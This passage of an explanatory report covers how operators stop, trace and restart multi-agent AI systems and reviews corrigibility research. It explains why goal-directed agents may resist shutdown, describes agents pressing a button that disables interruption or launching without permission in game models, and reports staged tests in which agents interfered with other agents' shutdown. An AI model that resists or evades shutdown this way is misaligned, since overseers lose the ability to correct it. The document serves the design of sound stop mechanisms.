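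Chains of delegation also overlap. The payment sub-agent might work for the purchasing department's orchestrator as well as for the one the operator is stopping. Cancelling it would halt unrelated purchases, but leaving it running might let it finish the cancelled work. *VERA* (2026), a method for withdrawing delegated authority, requires the operator to name the exact delegation to withdraw. An agent keeps running if it has another valid source of authority. Otherwise it must stop, even if it belongs to another company. Zhu and Wang add that the shared agent must get fresh permission from the remaining source before it continues any job it began under the withdrawn one.

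*Central revocation* acts on the agents' accounts, so it can stop agents that nobody can find. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for giving agents their own login keys, revoking an agent at the company's login service also destroys the keys it uses elsewhere. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes a small experiment that planted a fake credential as bait and revoked any agent that used it. This caught three agents from a group attacking a test server, and the server refused all 58 of their later requests. The other agents kept their access because each had its own identity. In another run, a legitimate agent used the fake credential even though it already had the correct key, and it lost its access too.

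All the requests in that experiment went through one gateway. When there are several services, the revocation has to reach each of them, and any service it doesn't reach will keep accepting the agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, describes a related fault in which a system checks permissions only at start-up, so someone can exploit an approval that is no longer valid. Agents may also have passed credentials to unrecorded sub-agents. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes designs that avoid this by having an intermediary keep the credentials. The agent never holds a credential it could pass on, so the operator can cut off access in one place.

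Under all three methods, an agent that receives no message keeps running. A *lease* reverses this by giving the agent permission for a limited time, say 10 seconds, after which the services it uses refuse its requests unless someone has renewed the lease. Stopping the agent then no longer depends on a stop command reaching it. Even an agent that nobody knew about will stop, as long as it needs a lease to act and the lease server doesn't automatically renew for anyone who asks. However, a network fault can also stop healthy agents, perhaps in the middle of a job. If leases are renewed about every three seconds, one lost message does no harm, but a 15-second outage would still stop every agent.

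### Illustration: 25 agents

The numbers in this example are invented. One orchestrator has 4 sub-agents with 5 workers each, which makes 1 + 4 + 20 = 25 agents. Each takes an action every 2 seconds, or 0.5 actions per second. The operator ends only the orchestrator. The number of actions the others can still take is:

**agents not reached × action rate × remaining lifetime**

At 0.5 actions per second each, the other 24 agents can take 24 × 0.5 × 300 = 3,600 actions if their credentials last another 300 seconds. With a 10-second lease that only the orchestrator's harness can renew, they can take at most 24 × 0.5 × 10 = 120 actions.

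The lease has to depend on the agent that the operator ends. Suppose the orchestrator renews the sub-agents' leases and the sub-agents renew the workers'. A sub-agent could give its workers another 10 seconds just before its own lease runs out. If they all did, the 4 sub-agents would take 20 actions and the 20 workers 200, or 220 in total. *Agent Authenticator* has a rule that an agent's permission can't outlast that of the agent that delegated to it, which would bring the total back to 120.

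A company can also use the formula to choose a lease. If it can tolerate 60 stray actions, it needs a lease of 60 ÷ (24 × 0.5) = 5 seconds. The formula assumes a fixed number of agents, but some agents can create others, so Zhan and colleagues' system gives each branch a quota as well as a lease.

The last column of this table covers the case where the operator orders all 25 agents from earlier to stop but one message is lost. Credentials last 300 seconds, except under the lease.

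| Method | If one message is lost | If an agent or channel is unknown | Actions still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | One agent continues | The agent continues | 150 |
| Down the chain | A sub-agent and its 5 workers continue | An agent with no recorded parent continues | 900 |
| Central revocation | Every agent can still use the service that missed the notice | The agent loses only the accounts that the operator knows about | Up to 3,750, if all the agents use that service |
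| Lease | A lost renewal stops a healthy agent | The agent stops at expiry if it needs a lease to act | About 120, as before |

Leases do best in this comparison, but 10 seconds is still a long time for an agent that moves money. A sensible design would probably use a broadcast for speed, a lease to stop any agents the broadcast misses, and central revocation for the few accounts where a single action could do serious damage. All of these work better with a register of agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes recording each agent's owner, permitted tools and right to create sub-agents before the agent receives any credentials.

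### Agents that have already used the bad output

Sometimes the operator wants to stop only the agents that a fault has affected. These may not be the agents closest to the fault in the agent hierarchy. For example, if an invoice-reading agent approves a forged invoice and the payment sub-agent has already read the approval, stopping the invoice-reading agent won't stop the payment.

Zhan and colleagues measured this problem on a smart-home system. A planning agent gave a household assistant a faulty schedule, and the assistant used it to control a lamp. A separate automation agent controlled other devices without reading the schedule. In one set of runs, the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant had started work:

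| Response to the late alert | Wrong lamp commands per run | Automation commands preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 10 |
| Block the planner's faulty output | 13 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's whole team | 0 | 10 |
| Block every device | 0 | 0 |
| Trace who read the schedule and halt them | 0 | 10 |

Blocking the source was useless by this point because the assistant already had the schedule in its memory. When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, blocking the source prevented every wrong command, and all 45 of the assistant's answers were correct. Tracing did no better here than stopping the whole team because every agent was affected. It should be more useful when only some agents are affected, and Zhan and colleagues report large savings in their other tests.

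Cancelling actions that are already queued isn't enough either. In the group's workflow tests, 76 harmful actions were still preventable when the alert came, and the affected agents had issued only 1 of them. The other 75 would have come from work that hadn't begun. The operator needs to find every agent that has read the bad output, so the system has to record which agents read which outputs as it runs.

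### Confirming that everything has stopped

Computer scientists worked on a version of this problem long before AI agents. In 1980, Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published a method for *termination detection*, which establishes when a job spread over many computers has finished. In terms of agents, it works like this:

1. The orchestrator starts the job and hands out tasks.
2. An idle agent that receives a task joins the job as a "child" of the sender. It doesn't acknowledge the task yet.
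3. If an agent that is already in the job receives another task, it acknowledges that task at once.
4. When an agent is idle and has no children left, it acknowledges its first task to its parent and leaves the job.
5. When the orchestrator is idle and has no children left, the whole job has finished.

In the 25-agent system, each sub-agent waits for its 5 workers, and the orchestrator waits for its 4 sub-agents. A sub-agent can't report that it has finished while any of its workers is still busy, so the operator knows which branch to inspect. A lost acknowledgement makes the job look unfinished, which is the safer error. But the method only detects when the agents have finished and doesn't stop them. The harness should send the acknowledgements, since a model might report that it has finished when it hasn't.

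An idle system may still be dangerous. Zhu and Wang point out that a scheduled job or a live credential can still cause an action when every process is idle. The method will miss the Friday rent payment unless it counts the payment as unfinished work. Conversely, a shared agent may be busy with work that nobody has asked to stop.

The operator may also want a list of the work that was under way, but inspecting the agents one by one can make that list wrong. Suppose the clerk looks at the payment agent and finds nothing waiting. The supplier-checking agent then approves invoice 311 and sends it to the payment agent. A second later, the clerk looks at the supplier-checking agent and finds nothing there either. The clerk's notes show no work under way, although invoice 311 is about to be paid.

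K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport solved this in 1985 with a *consistent snapshot*. The payment agent's harness records its own state and sends a special message called a marker to the supplier checker. When the marker arrives, the supplier checker's harness records its state and sends a marker back. If invoice 311 arrives after the payment agent's harness has recorded its state but before the marker comes back, the harness adds the invoice to the snapshot as a message in transit. With more agents, each harness sends markers to every agent it can message. The snapshot describes a state the system could have been in, even if it doesn't match any single instant, and no message is lost between one agent's record and another's.

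The method assumes that messages arrive intact and in the order sent, and the markers travel along every channel. These assumptions are reasonable for a company's own queues. But agents can also pass information through emails, shared files or web pages, which carry no markers. A snapshot also goes out of date if work continues, so an operator should block new work before taking one.

Zhu and Wang adapt both ideas to determine whether a cancelled agent's authority can still have any effect. Their protocol first ends the authority in a central record, so nobody can create new permissions from it. Each service then sets up a *fence*, a rule that refuses any later request made under the old authority. Finally, the services account for every message that was in transit between them. The protocol concludes that the authority can no longer have any effect, that it still can somewhere, or that the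 answer is unknown. If evidence is missing, the answer remains unknown however long the operator waits.

They tested the protocol on actions that were already scheduled when the stop came. Cancellation alone let the late action through in both cases, and ending the authority without a fence let it through in the one case they tried. Adding a fence blocked it in both cases. The tests used records on a local system, so they check the protocol's logic but not how it works with any bank or cloud service. Khan's fence blocked the late actions he had measured on all six frameworks, but only when every action had to pass through it. If an outside service offers no fence and no way to check for pending work, the operator can't know whether pending actions will still go through.

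Speed is also a problem for larger systems. Zhan and colleagues ran a stress test with 63 agents, whose logs all went to one central program. That program usually decided what to halt in under half a second, and sites typically confirmed its commands in about 40 milliseconds. But the logs it used to work out where to send commands arrived tens of seconds late, so it was acting on outdated information, and 79 harmful actions took effect after the alerts. Only 1 run of 22 had none. The system did detect that its information was incomplete, and it never declared the stop complete. When logs are that late, stopping every agent is probably safer than stopping selected ones.

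### Finishing, cancelling and reversing unfinished work

Once no new work can start, the operator has to deal with actions already under way. Some should finish. If an agent is moving customer records to a new database and has deleted half of them from the old one, it is safer to complete the copy than to leave the records split. Other actions, such as a payment scheduled for tomorrow, can be cancelled while the receiving system still allows it. The operator needs to reverse actions that have already taken effect, if possible.

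Database designers use *sagas* for jobs made of several steps that a computer can't undo all at once. Each step has a *compensating transaction*, which is a further action that offsets it. If the job fails after the third step, the program compensates for the third step, then the second, then the first. The payment job might look like this:

| Step | Compensating transaction |
|---|---|
| 1. Approve the invoice | Mark it as disputed |
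| 2. Set aside €40,000 in the budget | Release the money |
| 3. Tell the bank to pay | Ask the bank to recall the payment |
| 4. Email the supplier that the money is coming | Send a correction |

Undoing the steps in reverse order stops the company from releasing the €40,000 in its budget before it knows whether the bank can get the money back. But a strict saga would begin by correcting the email, and the forger may move the money in the meantime. The clerk should therefore call the bank first, then undo the remaining steps in the saga's order.

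A compensating transaction doesn't erase the original action. The bank may refuse the recall, and the supplier will have read the first email. Sagas also suit agents less well than ordinary software. The programmer of a payment system knows its steps in advance and can prepare a compensation for each, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes and may run a command nobody planned for. The harness can help by recording how to reverse each action before carrying it out. If an action can't be reversed and the stakes are high, that is a good reason to ask a person first.

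Someone also has to be able to carry out the reversals. The stopped agent is a poor choice because its judgement is in doubt and its bank credential may no longer work. A company needs a separate recovery account that can cancel and recall payments but can't make new ones.

### The order of the shutdown

In a chemical reactor whose contents give off heat as they react, operators shut off the feed first and keep the cooling and stirring running until the reaction has died down. If they cut all the power at once, the cooling would stop while the reaction was still producing heat. An agentic system also has parts that make trouble and parts that contain it, and the containing parts should generally stop last. A reasonable order would be:

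1. **Block new work.** Prevent the creation of agents, suspend scheduled tasks and close the queues. Otherwise the orchestrator may treat each stopped worker as a failure and start a replacement.
2. **Fence off the dangerous services.** The bank refuses new payments from the agents, even though they are still running.
3. **Record what is unfinished.** A snapshot at this point won't go out of date so quickly.
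4. **End the workers, then the sub-agents, then the orchestrator.** Each parent's harness stays up long enough to confirm that its children have ended.
5. **Settle the in-flight actions** through the recovery account.
6. **Revoke the remaining credentials,** including the recovery account's if nobody needs it any more.

Ending one agent can also mislead the agents waiting for its result. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes an orchestrator that can kill a single subtask. The orchestrator puts a "cancelled" notice where the result should be, and the tasks that depended on that result still run. It must also change what those tasks rely on, or the notice may end up in the final result. In the payments company, the payment agent must not treat a cancelled supplier check as one the supplier passed.

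An orderly stop takes time, during which agents may do more harm. If it took a minute and nothing restricted the 25 agents in the illustration, they could take 25 × 0.5 × 60 = 750 more actions. An abrupt halt, like a category 0 stop on a machine, is right when those actions would do more damage than leaving work unfinished. This is clearly the case when agents are copying customers' medical records to a public website, because the company can repair a half-written file but can't make the records private again. An abrupt halt is also right if the agents are interfering with the stop, since an orderly shutdown gives them longer to do so.

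The operator can make this choice separately for each part of the system, for example by cutting off access to the bank at once and then taking ten minutes to close down the agents that sort invoices. This works only if someone has decided in advance which services need an immediate fence, because nobody will have time to work it out during an emergency.

### Before restarting

The operator first needs to know what problem caused the stop and whether anyone has fixed it. This is easier to find out if the stopped agents and their records still exist. *Authorization Architectures* gives each agent one of four states (registered, active, suspended or retired) so that removing its access doesn't delete its history. A suspended agent can't act, but investigators can still find out who owned it and what it had permission to do.

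Next, someone should look for work left over from before the stop, because a queued message or a saved task can restart the old job as soon as the system is running. Zhu and Wang prevent this by giving the restarted agents a new grant of authority and never reviving the old one. The fences continue to reject anything that arrives under the old grant.

Resuming a saved task can also repeat completed actions. Khan tested what happens when a step performs an action and then pauses for human approval. In both the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, resuming reran the step from the beginning and repeated the action. LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft's Agent Framework and OpenAI's Agents SDK kept a record of completed work and didn't repeat it. Khan also reported a LangGraph fault in which a crash at the same point caused a duplicate action on one machine but not on another, so a successful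 test on one machine doesn't rule out duplicates on another. The company should compare the bank's list of payments with the agent's before resuming. It should also give every payment a unique number so that the bank can refuse a repeat.

The agents' memory needs checking too. In the smart-home runs with the late alert, the assistant gave no right answers after the lamp commands were halted, because its memory still contained the faulty schedule. Zhan and colleagues' system doesn't repair memory, so an operator would have to restore a copy from before the fault or remove the bad entries.

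Restarting in stages makes sense. The payment agent could begin with read-only access, then prepare payments for a person to approve, and only later pay small invoices by itself. Someone should also test the stop again at the first stage, particularly if it failed to reach an agent last time. Anthropic also restored its two withdrawn models in stages. According to Perez, it first trained a classifier (a filter) to block the demonstrated way around the safeguards, then made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July 2026, nearly three weeks after the withdrawal.

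## Whether agents have reason to accept a stop

Whether an agent would accept a stop matters even though an operator can revoke its credentials or cut its power without its cooperation. The operator has to notice a problem before ordering a stop, and an agent with a reason to avoid shutdown may act before then. Researchers use the term *corrigibility* for an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Most work on corrigibility uses mathematical models, in which words such as "want" and "believe" are shorthand for how an agent behaves.

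### Why shutdown conflicts with most goals

Suppose the payment agent has to pay 40 invoices by Friday and someone shuts it down after 25, so it misses its goal by 15. If it chooses whichever actions best serve the goal, it has a reason to avoid the shutdown, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct or made staying on part of the goal. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of this point, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same is true of nearly any goal that takes time to achieve.

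It seems that an AI system can have reason to resist shutdown even if no one programs it to preserve itself, since the payment agent's reason comes entirely from the invoices. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) mentions the opposite view, that such programming is necessary. But the conflict arises only if the agent can anticipate the stop and affect whether it happens. Thornley's example of a system without this conflict is MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind. It presumably doesn't know that people can shut it down, and it couldn't prevent them, so its goals make no difference.

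An agent can also have a reason to seek shutdown. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) point out in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that if shutdown scores zero, an agent that expects a negative score from continuing does better by switching itself off. A payment agent that loses points for every error might switch itself off before a difficult batch of invoices. Designers therefore want an agent that neither avoids nor seeks shutdown.

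### Learning from interruptions

An agent can also learn to avoid interruptions without reasoning about them. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing for that trip. These interruptions lower the average reward for a trip outside from 1 to 0.5, which gives the robot more incentive to stay indoors and sort boxes, even though the person only wanted to keep it dry.

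Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, as if the agent had decided to stop, rather than as something the world did to it. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if repeated interruptions don't affect what it eventually learns. In the long run, such an agent should choose the actions that would be best if it were never interrupted again.

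Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns:

- **Q-learning** estimates the value of an action from the immediate reward plus the value of the best action available next, whatever the agent actually does next. If an interruption forces the robot to stop at the door, Q-learning still values the door for the boxes outside. It is safely interruptible as long as it explores enough.
- **Sarsa** uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, including one that an interruption forces on it. It therefore learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having it learn from an action it would have chosen itself.
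- **Policy-gradient methods** adjust the agent's behaviour directly towards higher reward. Leike and colleagues say that these are not safely interruptible as they stand, although a simple change sometimes makes them so.

The result for policy-gradient methods matters most for present-day agents, because developers commonly use these methods to train language models. Leike and colleagues also built a small test of the problem. An agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, but the shorter path crosses a cell where it has a 50% chance of being held until the end. A longer path crosses a button that disables the interruption. The detour loses the agent a few points, while a 50% chance of missing the goal reduces its score by at least 25 points on average, so the agent scores highest by pressing the button.

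Safe interruptibility has two drawbacks for emergencies. The first is that Orseau and Armstrong let the button fail sometimes so that the agent can explore enough. The chance that it works rises towards 100% as the agent learns, but few operators would accept an emergency stop that works only some of the time. The second is that an agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it again has no reason to prepare for an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong describe an agent that people interrupt every night at 2 a.m. Ideally it would put its work in order first, but they think this may need "a completely different solution". An agent that is safely interruptible in their sense might start moving customer records at 1:59 and be stopped partway through.

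"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proves that even an idealised agent that no computer could run can be made safely interruptible. This is a good answer to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown, but it doesn't show that the agents people build will accept being shut down.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead describe an agent that tries to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. The person's decision to stop the agent is therefore useful evidence of what they want.

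Suppose that paying a genuine invoice is worth +10 to the payments company and paying a forged one is worth −20. The agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the invoice is genuine. It can pay at once, which in the game means bypassing the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the payment and wait for the clerk, who knows whether the invoice is genuine and will allow the payment or switch the agent off.

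If *u* is the value of the payment and E means the average over what the agent believes, the options are worth:

- **Acting:** E[*u*] = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- **Switching off:** 0
- **Waiting:** E[max(*u*, 0)] = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is worth E[max(*u*, 0)] because the clerk, who knows *u*, allows the payment when *u* is positive and stops it when *u* is negative. Since max(*u*, 0) is always at least as large as both *u* and 0, its average is at least as large as both E[*u*] and 0. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the payment could be either good or bad.

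This result holds only if the clerk's decision is related to the value of the payment. If the clerk tossed a coin, waiting would be worth half as much as acting, or −1, and the agent would do better to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a stop to a lightning strike, which gives the agent no information about what it should do.

Real clerks make mistakes. If this one makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, the company gets the genuine payment only 90% of the time and sometimes pays the forgery:

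0.6 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.1 × (−20) = 5.4 − 0.8 = 4.6

Waiting is still clearly the best option. But this changes if the agent is very confident:

| Agent's belief that the invoice is genuine | Acting | Waiting, clerk never errs | Waiting, clerk errs 10% of the time | Best option with the erring clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −17 | 1 | −0.9 | Switch off (0) |
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 | Wait |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 | Wait |
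| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 | Act |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | Act |

An agent that is certain the payment is worth +10 has nothing to learn from the clerk. Waiting is as good as acting if the clerk never errs, and worse if the clerk might wrongly block the payment. With these numbers, the agent prefers to act once its confidence exceeds about 95%.

Sometimes people would want an agent to ignore a stop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But an agent that is confident and wrong most needs an emergency stop, and in their off-switch game it has the least reason to accept one. An agent that is sure a forged invoice is genuine would pay it even if told to stop, for the same reason that the car would ignore the toddler.

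One response is to make agents less certain about what humans want. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI Off-Switch Problem as a Signalling Game*, find that an agent will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about this. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes an agent less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. The agent does best when its uncertainty matches the evidence. As it gets more evidence, it should become less uncertain, which gives it less reason to defer to the human.

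The game also assumes that the clerk is the agent's only source of information about what the company wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. For instance, the payment agent might be able to check the supplier's records.

The agent may also know things the clerk doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent can then sometimes do best by avoiding shutdown, even when the human is perfectly rational. Suppose the agent has confirmed the supplier's new bank account in a database that the clerk can't see. The clerk sees only an unfamiliar account number and would sensibly refuse the payment, so the agent has a reason to make it without permission. Showing the clerk the database entry would remove that reason.

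### The shutdown problem

Thornley considers agents more generally, including those that aren't trying to do what people want. He asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to cause or prevent that press, and otherwise does its job well. He calls this the *shutdown problem* and proves three theorems that show why it is difficult.

According to the first theorem, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause the press. Most of the six conditions are modest. For example, the agent has to think at least one step ahead and prefer a better chance of an outcome it likes. The theorem also assumes that the agent gives up nothing by trying to influence the button and doesn't mind doing so.

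This theorem would not apply to an agent that had no preference about the button. The second theorem is that a useful agent will rarely be so neutral. Thornley's example is an agent that can find 0 to 5 facts in either a short run, which ends in an early shutdown, or a long one. For runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2. It must then prefer a short run with 4 facts to that long run, because 4 facts are better than 3. The agent can therefore be indifferent between any given long run and at most one short run. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent must have a preference in at least 30 of them.

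According to the third theorem, an agent willing to give up something now for more later will sometimes also give up something now to cause or prevent a later shutdown. For example, suppose a payment agent prefers paying 5 invoices today and 8 tomorrow to paying 6 on both days, and prefers paying 6 on both days to paying 6 today and then shutting down. If its preferences are consistent, it must prefer the 5-and-8 plan to the plan that ends in shutdown, even though it pays one fewer invoice today. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up. This is awkward because patience is part of what makes an agent useful for long tasks.

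The theorems apply only to agents that satisfy all their conditions, so they don't prove that every useful agent will resist shutdown. To avoid that resistance, a designer has to find a condition that the agent can safely break, and Thornley considers several candidates.

One approach is to train the agent to dislike interfering with the shutdown button. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident the dislike was strong enough and covered every form of interference. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a more formal version, in which a small set of goals guarantees corrigibility in a one-step off-switch game where the agent and the human each see only part of the situation. These agents rank their goals in strict order, so no gain on the task can outweigh a safety goal. This addresses the concern about strength, but a designer still has to train those goals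 into a model, which is the part Thornley doubts.

Another proposal adjusts the agent's rewards so that it always expects to do equally well whether or not someone presses the button. Thornley thinks this has some promise, but he notes that earlier researchers found several ways such agents are still unsafe to shut down.

Thornley himself was pursuing a candidate solution that drops the condition that the agent can always compare two outcomes. A person might have no preference between two careers and still have none after one of them offers an extra €100 a year. Someone who was indifferent between the careers would then prefer the one with the extra €100. An agent could similarly lack a preference between any short run and any long run, while still preferring more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. It would then be useful but have no reason to change how long it runs.

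This avoids the second theorem more neatly than the other proposals do. But the agent might also neglect sensible precautions against crashes, since a crash also only shortens its run. Nobody can confirm what a language model prefers by reading its code. Perez concludes that engineers have made real progress against resistance to shutdown but have "stopped short of a robust solution", which seems fair.

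### Agents that accept a stop alone but not together

Agents that each accept correction when alone may not accept it in a group. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows this with two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign. Each agent can launch its campaign without permission, wait for the marketing manager's decision, or scrap it. The manager knows what each campaign is worth but sometimes makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake.

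Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. If the other agent has scrapped its campaign, waiting is worth 0.49 and launching 0.48, so each agent would wait. If both campaigns run, however, campaign 1 gets 40% of a shared budget and campaign 2 gets 60%. Agent 1 then expects 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.6 × (−0.48), or about −0.10.

The table below gives what agent 1 expects, then what agent 2 expects. It omits scrapping, which is always the worst choice here.

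| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Suppose both agents plan to wait. Agent 1 can raise its expected result from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 would then expect 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Agent 1's expected result falls to −0.10, but returning to waiting would lower it further, to −0.18. Neither agent can do better by changing its choice alone, so both launch without permission, although each would expect a better result if both waited.

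Each agent launches its campaign without waiting because the manager could otherwise run only the other agent's campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. Neither agent objects to the manager or to shutdown itself.

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that this can't happen if the total value of the agents' actions is the sum of their separate values. What one agent does then makes no difference to whether another should wait, so if each agent accepts correction when acting alone, the whole group does. Two agents that pay different suppliers from separate budgets nearly meet this condition, but agents that share a budget don't, because a payment by one may leave too little money for the other.

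The example is somewhat sensitive to its numbers. Given the uncertainty and human error it assumes, a single agent waits only if it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5, so 0.48 is almost at the limit. Agrawal and colleagues say they found the same failure with many other ways of combining the agents' results, which suggests that it isn't limited to these numbers. But their agents choose at the same time and can't communicate. Communication might help them agree to wait, or might help one mislead the other.

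The most practical of their suggestions for a company is to divide work so that the agents' results are as independent as possible. Testing each agent's response to a stop separately isn't enough when agents share a budget or another resource.

### What staged tests can show

In September 2026, Knecht, Schaller and colleagues published tests of 17 AI models. Agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs, according to the Financial Express. The rate varied with the number of agents and how hard the shutdown was to reverse. An explicit instruction not to interfere lowered the rate but didn't bring it to zero, so it is worth including but isn't enough by itself.

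Agents may interfere with a stop more often in staged tests than in ordinary use, because the tests can put unusual pressure on them, or less often, because they can tell they are being tested. An agent that interferes in a test might still be unable to defeat a well-designed stop. The rates also don't measure why the agents interfered, so they don't confirm the theory of the multi-agent game, in which each agent is trying to prevent a bad decision about the other's project.

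### Stops from strangers

An agent can also be too willing to stop. The agent that shut itself down for a stranger using its owner's display name acted as many people would want a corrigible agent to act, but it obeyed the wrong person.

The off-switch game helps explain why this is a failure. Waiting was worth 6 to the payment agent because the clerk knew whether the invoice was genuine. A stranger who orders every payment to stop reduces that value to 0, because the company then never pays a genuine invoice. The actual value could be below 0, since the game assumes that switching off does no harm.

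Orseau and Armstrong intended their agents to be interruptible only in ways the designers specify, such as by a digitally signed message, and not by anyone at any time. The harness should check the signature, because the model receives only text, which doesn't reliably show who wrote it. A display name or a sentence on a web page shouldn't count as proof of authority.

Under strict checks, the person who first notices a problem may not have the right key to stop the agent. One compromise is to let many employees pause the payment agent but require proof of authority to delete its files, transfer its rights or start it again. A mistaken pause would delay some payments, but the company could easily undo the pause.

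## What a record of an agent's decisions can show

After the clerk pauses the payment agent, the company still has to find out why the agent paid a forged invoice. If another agent made the mistake, the next forged invoice may be paid as soon as payments restart. The company needs the decision record to find the cause, and it can use only what its harnesses stored before anything went wrong.

### Following one payment back through three agents

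Suppose three agents handled invoice 311. These entries are invented, but they contain the fields an investigator would need:

| Field | Invoice reader | Supplier checker | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:01:05 | 14:02:20 | 14:03:10 |
| Agent | reader-07 | checker-02 | payer-04 |
| Owner | Accounts | Purchasing | Accounts |
| Instruction received | Read new invoices (orchestrator) | Check the supplier (message 881) | Pay invoice 311 (message 882) |
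| Data read | The emailed invoice | Message 881 only | Message 882 |
| Tool called | Document reader | Approval form | Bank transfer |
| Result | Amount and account number extracted | Invoice approved | Bank accepted €40,000 |
| Permission used | Read the invoice inbox | Approve suppliers | Pay up to €50,000 |
| Message sent | 881, to checker-02 | 882, to payer-04 | 883, to the orchestrator |

The investigator starts with the bank, where someone used payer-04's credential to send €40,000. Payer-04 acted on message 882, which came from checker-02. Checker-02 approved the invoice after reading only message 881 and never opened the company's supplier file. Reader-07 had copied the account number accurately from the forgery. The fault is therefore in the supplier check, so the company should stop checker-02 and review everything else it approved.

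Without the message numbers, Payer-04's entry would contain only an instruction to pay invoice 311, and the investigator wouldn't know whether it came from the checker, the orchestrator or a person. If all three agents shared one login at the bank, the investigator couldn't even tell which of them had paid.

Losing the "data read" field would probably do more harm, because nobody would notice it was missing. The record would still lead to checker-02, but its approval would look normal. The company might blame reader-07, restart the checker and pay the next forgery. The other fields mostly help people decide what to do. The result shows whether the money was sent, the permission shows whether the agent exceeded its authority, and the owner field names the person to call.

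ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend recording most of this, including a single log of all exchanges between agents and the chain of grants behind any delegated permission. In one of their scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a procurement agent's authority to approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action. An investigator would need to see where the agent's instructions came from as well as which agent acted.

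The agencies also warn that these logs become very large and repetitive. A harness that stores the agent's whole history at every call saves the same invoice many times. It can instead store each document once and refer to it in later entries.

### Keeping the record intact

An agent can destroy evidence without having a motive to. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to write to those files. The agencies therefore recommend giving agents no write access to logs and having a person review any request to delete a log before it is carried out.

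The harness should write the log, but an agent that can run commands on the harness's machine might still be able to change the file. A safer design sends each entry to a separate server that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones. The harness should send one entry before it carries out a request and another when the result arrives. If the power fails in between, the clerk will see a payment request with no recorded result and know to call the bank.

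The company can also make tampering detectable by chaining the entries. Each entry includes a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from its own contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone alters entry 50, its hash no longer matches the one used in entry 51. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash, so the company should regularly send the latest one to another organisation.

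An entry may still be false or incomplete. The agencies point out that a tool may do things the system doesn't monitor, which is another reason to compare the log with the bank's records.

### Identifying an agent to outsiders

The bank can't identify an agent from a name such as payer-04. If an agent causes trouble at several companies, each can cancel its own key, but the keys don't show that the same agent was responsible.

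*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each *instance*, meaning one running agent with its own user and history. Two instances of the same model can behave differently, for example because an attacker has hijacked one of them. The ID would contain numbers for the system and the instance, and could link to past incidents. Several companies could then report the same ID to the deployer, who would know which agent to shut down.

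An agent's ID would also link to the agent that created it and to any agents it has created. In one example, a user's agent creates sub-agents with several providers to make scam calls. The telephone company stores each caller's ID, and investigators follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The paper acknowledges that police could also trace internet addresses, so in this case the IDs might only save time.

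People must also be able to trust the ID. An encrypted connection prevents an attacker from changing the ID in transit, and a digital signature exposes a forged one. An attacker might still attach a genuine ID to a different agent, unless the deployer ties the ID to each of the agent's outputs. Because a stolen ID could implicate an innocent owner, Chan and colleagues advise against treating an ID as conclusive evidence.

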